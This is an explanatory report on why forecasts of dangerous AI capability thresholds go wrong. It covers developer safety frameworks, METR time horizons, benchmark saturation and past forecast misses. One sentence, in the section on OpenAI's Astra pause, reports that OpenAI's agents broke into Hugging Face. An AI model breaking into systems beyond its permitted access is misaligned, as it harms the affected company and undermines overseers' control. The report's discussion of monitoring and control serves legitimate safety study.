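# Why forecasts of dangerous AI capability thresholds go wrong

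## What is a threshold forecast, and where can error enter?

A threshold forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will reach a dangerous capability threshold, or of how likely that is by a given date. Such a threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government judges that an AI system could contribute to severe harm, and it usually comes with a promise of extra safeguards. Most thresholds concern help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. Developers, governments and independent forecasters make these predictions because safeguards take time to build.

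### What developers mean by a threshold

The thresholds come mostly from AI companies' own safety policies. In these, a company names a worrying ability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to certain measures if a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight of the twelve give conditions under which they would halt development.

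OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its first threshold for biology, "High", at models that give novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Only help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered counts.

OpenAI's top level for cyberattacks is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human involved. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal.

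Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one. Anthropic (2026) specifies that this means progress in what AI systems can do, not the productivity of its researchers.

A developer takes on obligations when its model crosses a threshold. At High, OpenAI commits to safeguards against misuse before it releases the model and to tighter security during development. At Critical, the safeguards must cover development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it gets to the dangerous level. Staff then work out how close the model is to that level and draw up a response. If the model has reached it, Google releases the model only after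 an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI went through this in 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on evaluations from "the past few days", that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the designation.

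A few days of testing led to weeks of work on safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training, a large training run still on hold, and many Astra workloads still waiting for secure environments. Monitoring alone took up roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The threshold was not the only cause, since OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, a good forecast would have let OpenAI do more of the work beforehand.

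Sometimes a forecast takes the place of the test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met its AI-research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic believed that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain.

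### How anyone knows how close a model is

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do. In cybersecurity, testers might have a model attack a practice network and count how many machines it takes over. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before it first releases a new leading model outside the company, and again if it later changes the model substantially.

The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or a bigger computing budget. A determined attacker may try harder than the testers did, which Google cites as a reason for conservative testing. Google makes an exception for AI research because it thinks nobody is likely to put significantly more effort into that than it does, so it may also use its own rate of progress in AI research as evidence. In October 2024,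 Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try many times and keeping the best attempt. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available help, such as an internet search. The amount measured depends as much on the baseline as on the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Comparing a new model with last year's model will show much less uplift than using either of those baselines.

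The time horizon is the measure best suited to forecasting. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers collect tasks, record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR, which developed the measure, put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This is how long such tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes them far faster, and it fails half of them.

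### The simplest forecast

Suppose a model's ability today is $H_0$, the dangerous level is $H^*$, and ability doubles every $D$ months. After $t$ months ability stands at $H_0 \times 2^{t/D}$. Setting that equal to $H^*$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

In words: count the doublings between here and the threshold, then multiply by the time each one takes.

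Take a hypothetical case. The best model today has a time horizon of 4 hours, the danger begins at 160 hours (about a month of full-time work), and the horizon doubles every 4 months. The threshold is 40 times the starting level, which is about 5.3 doublings, so the forecast is about 21 months. Changing one input at a time moves the date a good deal:

| Case | Starting level | Doubling time | Threshold | Months until crossing |
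|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4 hours | 4 months | 160 hours | about 21 |
| Slower doubling | 4 hours | 7 months | 160 hours | about 37 |
| Model better than measured | 8 hours | 4 months | 160 hours | about 17 |
| Lower threshold | 4 hours | 4 months | 40 hours | about 13 |

An error of a factor of two in the starting level shifts the forecast by one doubling time, here 4 months, whether the threshold is close or far away. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling still to come, so its effect grows with distance. If the threshold were only 16 hours, two doublings away, the slower pace would delay the crossing by 6 months instead of 16. The difficulty in forecasting a very near threshold is therefore mainly in knowing where the models and the threshold are today, while the pace matters more for a threshold that is years away.

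To get a probability from the formula, a forecaster gives each input a range of possible values. For example, someone who thinks doubling times of 4 and 7 months are equally likely, and is certain of the other inputs, should put a 50% probability on AI reaching the threshold within two years.

In its original time horizon work, METR found that horizons doubled every 6 to 7 months over the long run, and extended that trend to forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Developers need shorter-range forecasts to plan their tests, because they have to judge whether a model could cross a threshold before the next round. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin for this, sized for a sixfold scale-up. In its 2024 review, the company conceded that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates in one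 domain.

### Four places for error to enter

The first input is the starting level. METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the 160-hour threshold and the 4-month doubling time, the formula gives a forecast of about 26 months from the low end and about 12 months from the high end, a difference of about 14 months from this input alone. A trend line through many models is steadier than any one measurement, which is why METR trusts the slope more than the horizon of a particular model.

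The doubling time is less certain than it looks. The METR researcher who stands by the long-run figure of 6 to 7 months also reports that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months. A forecaster has to decide which stretch of the past to extend, because the formula doesn't settle that. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, though there is a reasonable argument that it will shrink. METR points to a forecasting model from the AI Futures group in which one parameter, for how quickly the doublings speed up or slow down, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that parameter. Developers see their own progress first, but they too can be slow to notice a change of pace. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement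 threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic acknowledged it had not always spotted significant accelerations immediately.

Error can also enter through the threshold. No framework quoted above states its danger level in hours. Google's cyber level, for example, is enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A forecaster has to convert those words into a number of hours before the formula can give a date, and two careful people could easily pick 40 and 160. The companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's AI-research threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for the same field is either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Google's levels is AI that can do the whole job of any of its capability research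 teams at comparable cost. A forecast for one of these thresholds doesn't apply to the others, and a company may reword its threshold before anyone reaches it.

Finally, error can enter through the formula's assumed link between a test score and real harm. METR measured time horizons mostly on software and research tasks. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. If an attack depended on that kind of work, even the smaller factor would reduce the 4-hour starting level to 6 minutes and lengthen the forecast from 21 months to about 43, assuming the same doubling time. The required reliability can also differ. An attack with one chance to succeed may need a success rate of 98% or more, and a 50% time horizon gives very little information about performance at that level.

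### Bias and noise

Errors in these inputs are either noise, which makes some readings too high and others too low with no preferred direction, or bias, which tends to shift readings in one direction.

Suppose a model's true time horizon is 8 hours, so that the correct forecast in the example is about 17 months. If half of all testers measure 4 hours and the other half 16, their forecasts are 21 months and 13 months, and the average is right. Now suppose every tester runs the model with the same poor software, and they all measure 4 hours. Every forecast is then 21 months, which is four months too late, and adding more testers would only make everyone more confident in the wrong date.

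Systematic error, or bias, is the more troubling kind because agreement between forecasters doesn't reveal it, but it can be corrected given a good estimate of its direction and size. The harm also depends on the direction. If the predicted date is too late, the dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards do. If it is too early, a company delays products and spends money sooner than it had to, and people may take the next warning less seriously.

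The first question is whether past forecasts have missed in one direction, which we can check against the record. The starting level then raises the questions of what happens to a forecast when models max out the test, and how much ability testers miss because of how they run the model. The doubling time raises the questions of whether a trend still holds after the test behind it is replaced, and how new training methods affect a trend line drawn through older models.

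The threshold raises three more questions: whether its wording will still mean the same thing when somebody judges it, which AI system counts as having crossed it, and whether the danger level moves as defenders and attackers adapt. On the link to harm, the questions are whether tests overstate or understate real-world danger, and how old the evidence is by the time an uplift study is published. People's interests can bias any of the inputs, so it matters who gains from an early or a late date. We need to answer these questions to separate the errors that forecasters can correct from those they cannot, and to decide what threshold forecasts are good for.

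## Do past forecasts miss in one direction?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given test score have more often been too late than too early. But the record is short, and the pattern looks different for forecasts of what people can do with the AI. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted AI test scores a year ahead. Models scored far above the forecast on competition mathematics but below it on recognising deliberately altered images.

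### Forecasts that came too late

The clearest miss in a dangerous field comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues polled 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. The experts came from top molecular biology labs, biosecurity think tanks and similar places, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and lab work.

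The researchers asked participants for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then for the same probability if AI had reached a stated ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030.

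The experts had tied that result to a fivefold rise in risk, so the researchers worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test whether models had reached it. They found that o3, an OpenAI model, already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025. The median forecast date was more than five years too late. Models could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats by then, which was a second ability in the study.

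The check came only months after the survey, so a wrong doubling time can't explain a miss this large. The models must already have been much closer to the virologists than the participants believed. The researchers measured the virologists' performance only after the survey, so participants had to guess both the models' starting level and the threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed,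 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

Mythos had already passed the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left. A record can only rise, so the experts will be right only if progress nearly stopped in May. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run figure. With a four-month doubling time, 1.5 hours would grow to about 6.4 hours over the same period.

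The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to reconcile with any recent pace. Their median year for reaching an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030. Combined with their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, that implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but the experts evidently expected a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' median year was 2028.

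METR has since changed its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on 20 November, also warns that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If the four-month pace had held from Mythos onwards, the 80% horizon would have been about 9 hours by the date of the update, but this extrapolates from one strong model.

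A forecast about unwritten reasoning also seems to have failed within months. Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, so it matters how much the model can work out without writing anything. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, measured time horizons for such immediate answers. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the 50% horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, the same team tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning), puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

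The size of that miss is uncertain. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 tests, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve properly, and the raw fit gave 150 minutes. The team then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would score zero on them all, and got about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the maxed-out tests instead gave about 9 minutes, so all three estimates are above 7 minutes.

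Astra did at least as well as the older GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests. The least favourable estimate for Astra uses only the 16 tests that still give a usable horizon individually. Their median is 2 to 3 minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, but they leave out the tests on which Astra did best. Astra's ability clearly rose, and the forecast was probably too slow, but the data don't support saying it was three years too slow.

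The case closest to an official threshold is about AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter writer Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In an 11-week investigation published in November, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

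If AI accounts for just over half of it, AI's contribution is about 1.45 times, which is above Greenblatt's range. The same calculation gives 1.25 at the low end of METR's interval, which is within his range. So his forecast was probably too low, but METR's numbers don't quite rule it out.

### Forecasts that ran ahead

The best example of the opposite error also comes from biology. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three lab tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

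| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no statistically significant difference. The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. After seeing the result, forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to give a 7% success rate with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

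*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows. The group has graded itself by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, something it places a year after publication would take 16 months.

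The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measures with numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario forecast, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction.

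The group judged one dangerous-capability prediction, an AI that could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons, to be on track. Its evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to a higher biological risk level, but those decisions don't show what a terrorist could do with the models.

The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from August, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation. The group also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects as described. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the group expects that in mid-2027 the leading company will have an AI it would rather keep than its human programmers.

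*AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In November, METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, so Zvi argues that reality is now several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's number is the growth in test scores from all causes, so the two figures are less comparable than they look.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend would predict. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

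Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 may also prove too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it a probability of about 6%. The forecast can't count as a miss yet because its date hasn't passed.

### How much a few cases can show

People retell surprising misses and forget the forecasts that came out about right, so a list of questions fixed in advance is a better guide to whether forecasts miss in one direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such list, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress.

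| Test | Score when asked | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The biggest miss was on hacking, the test closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests that many respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. These mistakes are fixable, but one test is weak evidence that forecasts usually predict hacking capabilities too late.

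The same survey had questions about OpenAI's risk levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cyber level would rise from low to medium during 2025, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% that the biological and chemical level would go from medium to high. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could judge it.)

Three events forecast at 60%, 65% and 30% all happened. The 30% forecast was not necessarily bad, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. If the events were independent, the chance of all three happening was 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30, or about 12%. But one wave of better models could raise all three capability levels at once, and in the extreme case the joint chance would be 30%, the probability of the least likely event. Three correlated successes are therefore little more evidence than one. The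 same applies to misses on round-number dates like 2030, because a group that underrates the general pace of AI will be wrong about virology, hacking and programming together.

Timing distorts the record too. A forecast for the 2030s can already have proved too late, as the virology one did, but nobody can show that it was too early until the 2030s arrive. The biorisk study described thirteen AI capability scenarios, and the Institute reports one ability as reached and another as probably reached. The rest can't yet be counted as misses in either direction. If a forecaster gives each of thirteen independent events a 5% chance of happening within a few months, two or more will happen about 14% of the time even if every probability is right. Only short-range forecasts, such as those in *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey, have had a fair chance to miss in both directions, and they did.

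Forecast revisions can also reveal bias, because the direction of an unbiased forecaster's next revision shouldn't be predictable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The median in one large survey moved 13 years earlier in a single year. This suggests the older forecasts were too late, but they were about general AI rather than specific dangerous capabilities, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. The RAND report also concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

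The two biology studies suggest that the direction of the error depends on what people are forecasting. Experts underestimated how well AI would answer virologists' questions, and a different group overestimated how much AI would help novices at a lab bench. Moving every biological forecast earlier would have improved the first prediction and made the second worse.

Even the experts' own view of how much danger the test score signals looks shaky. In the 2025 study, they forecast that an AI matching top virologists would raise the annual risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues asked a similar question after o3 had reached that level, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The respondents were different people, the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and some respondents may have been counting on safeguards. But the simplest explanation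 is that many of them no longer thought, or had never thought, that the test score raised the risk that much.

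## What happens to a forecast when models max out the test?

Forecasting from test scores works only while better models get better scores. Once the leading models get almost everything right, their scores no longer show which is better, and researchers call the test saturated. A percentage score flattens as it approaches 100%, so anyone who extends the trend predicts a slowdown that isn't happening. A time horizon has no maximum, but once models can do most of the longest tasks in the test, the estimate depends heavily on the curve researchers fit and can be too high or too low.

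Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models scored near the maximum and the gaps between them were within the noise. Older tests were saturated more often, and keeping the questions secret made little difference. The researchers call it stagnation when the top models are tied well below the maximum, which a later advance may end.

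A flat score on one test can hide progress on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 80.8% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, against 80.9% for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 37.6% to 68.8%. A forecaster who looked only at the programming test would have seen no progress.

### How steady progress comes to look like a slowdown

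Suppose every task on a test takes a skilled person one hour, a model with a time horizon of $h$ hours passes a share $h/(h+1)$ of the tasks, and the horizon doubles every four months.

| Month | Time horizon | Score | Gain since last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | |
| 4 | 2 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 8 | 4 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 12 | 8 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 16 | 16 hours | 94% | 5 points |
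| 20 | 32 hours | 97% | 3 points |

The horizon doubles in every row, but the last gain in score is about a sixth of the first. If the danger began at a horizon of 160 hours, models would reach it about nine months after the last row, while their score would rise only from 97% to 99.4%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores would expect very little change in those nine months.

Converting the score into odds, meaning successes per failure, fixes this. The odds in the table are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the steady doubling reappears. But the odds are unreliable when a model fails only a few questions. On a 50-question test, 97% and 99% differ by one question, and if two questions have wrong answer keys, even a model that answers every question correctly will score only 96%.

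AI models have quickly maxed out hacking tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, says his AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater has an interest in making this claim because he sells such agents, but Anthropic and the British government have had similar trouble with their own tests.

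### Fitting a curve without long enough tasks

Time horizons were supposed to avoid the ceiling by measuring ability in hours. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, which take skilled people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It runs each task several times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shape along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

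Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with length. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

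$$h_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To estimate a model's horizon $h$, METR needs tasks that the model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails. If the model passes everything, a larger $h$ always makes the results more probable, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. If it fails only a few tasks, the estimate is finite but very unstable.

For a hypothetical model that passes 95% of one-hour tasks in a test whose longest tasks take four hours, the formula gives the following.

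| Success on four-hour tasks | Fitted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 hours |
| 85% | 29 hours |
| 90% | 236 hours |

If the test has ten four-hour tasks, passing one more of them raises the estimated horizon from 14 hours to 236. Both numbers are far beyond any task the model attempted, so the test can't show which is closer to the truth. Ten 30-hour tasks would help a lot, because the curve with the 14-hour horizon predicts that the model would pass about three of them, and the curve with the 236-hour horizon predicts seven or eight.

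The estimate of GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning had this problem, which is why adding a few imaginary failures cut it so sharply.

### One model, several horizons

In March 2026, METR tested how much its own choices mattered. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so was closest to the test's upper limit.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
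|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon fell even though METR had improved its record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally failed easy ones. To fit those failures, the whole curve had to be shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve became steeper, which reduced the 50% horizon by a quarter and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

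The third row leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since a developer could have trained its model on them. Leaving them out changed the horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that 40% came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems of which METR uses five. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at problems of this kind, in which case a handful of tasks added nearly five hours to its horizon.

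The last row deals with errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of three of a task's true length. When it has no successful human attempt, it uses researchers' guesses, and it estimates that 80% of those are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated them, so a task listed at 20 hours may really take 10. METR's correction for this cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%, but METR stresses that the method is uncertain and that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

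METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting success against task length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. So switching to the 80% horizon, which is shorter and has more tasks near its length, doesn't remove the problem.

Most of these changes lowered the horizons of the newest models and had less effect on older ones. An error in the newest model's horizon affects a forecast twice, because it changes both the starting level and the estimated pace. Suppose a forecaster estimates the pace by comparing Opus 4.6 only with the best model a year earlier, which had a horizon of 2 hours. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 4.6 months and a 160-hour threshold is about 17 months away. If its horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time is 6.5 months and the threshold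 is about 29 months away. A saturating set of tasks can therefore make progress look faster than it is and the forecast come too early, whereas a percentage score would have shown a false slowdown.

Fitting a trend through many models reduces the effect of the error. METR notes that nearly all of the alternatives fall within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Those intervals come from redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and don't account for the choice of curve or errors in the human times, so the full uncertainty is larger.

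### "At least 16 hours"

METR could not give a precise number for the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. It tested an early version in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR said the tasks could still show that a much stronger model was stronger, but that measurements in this range were too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation. It added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

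With a 160-hour threshold and a four-month doubling time, the low end of the interval puts the crossing about 17 months away and the high end about 6. Using 16 hours gives 13 months, but the estimate is "at least" 16 hours, so forecasters who treat it as a best estimate will tend to predict too late a date. Leaving Mythos out of the trend because METR can't measure it well has the same effect if Mythos was ahead of the trend.

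The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran into the same limit in its hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks in which models find and exploit weaknesses in target systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours.

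Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time, even though AISI limited its token budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same limit, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. When AISI removed the limit for the whole set, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate time horizons.

Solving six out of six tasks is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that could solve only 61% of eight-hour hacking tasks would still solve all six in a random sample about 5% of the time. The result is compatible with a success rate on eight-hour tasks of anywhere from about 60% to 100%, and it gives almost no information about 40-hour tasks. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's earlier trend, in which the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its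 tasks were of little help in finding out because the models had already solved nearly all of them.

### What sceptics say about the long tasks

Critics pointed out the shortage of long tasks well before Mythos. In 2025, the leading models' horizons passed through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks, and the subjects of many were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. Repeated attempts don't make up for having so few tasks. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on the first two groups adds almost no information.

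METR responded mainly by building more tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models (METR, 2026). But in its progress report for February, METR described the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated" (METR, 2026).

Critics also argued that the logistic curve itself produces the steady exponential trend. A METR researcher, speaking for himself, replied that many other curves give the same trend. METR's alternative fits support this claim for models in the middle of the range, but the claim is weaker for models at the edge of the range, where every curve lacks data.

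In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes models' progress on tasks under 30 minutes will tend to overstate how quickly later models should improve, which leads to forecast dates that are too early.

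### When no test can rule the danger out

To check that a model is below a threshold, developers often pick tasks that any model above it should be able to do. A model that fails them must be below the threshold. Passing doesn't prove that a model is above it, because a model can do these easier tasks without having the dangerous ability. Once a model passes, the developer no longer has this evidence that the model is safe, but the pass isn't evidence that it is dangerous.

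This happened to Anthropic with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's next AI-research threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 meant Anthropic could be confident that a model hadn't reached the threshold. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. On another task, speeding up a piece of code, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold and a 190-fold speedup with the standard one.

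Opus 4.6 did not max out every test. It passed 66% of the harder checks on a compiler it had to write, below the 90% pass mark, and solved 21 of 45 difficult programming problems, just under half, on a test meant for a lower checkpoint. But Anthropic judged that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence and decided to drop a large part of them.

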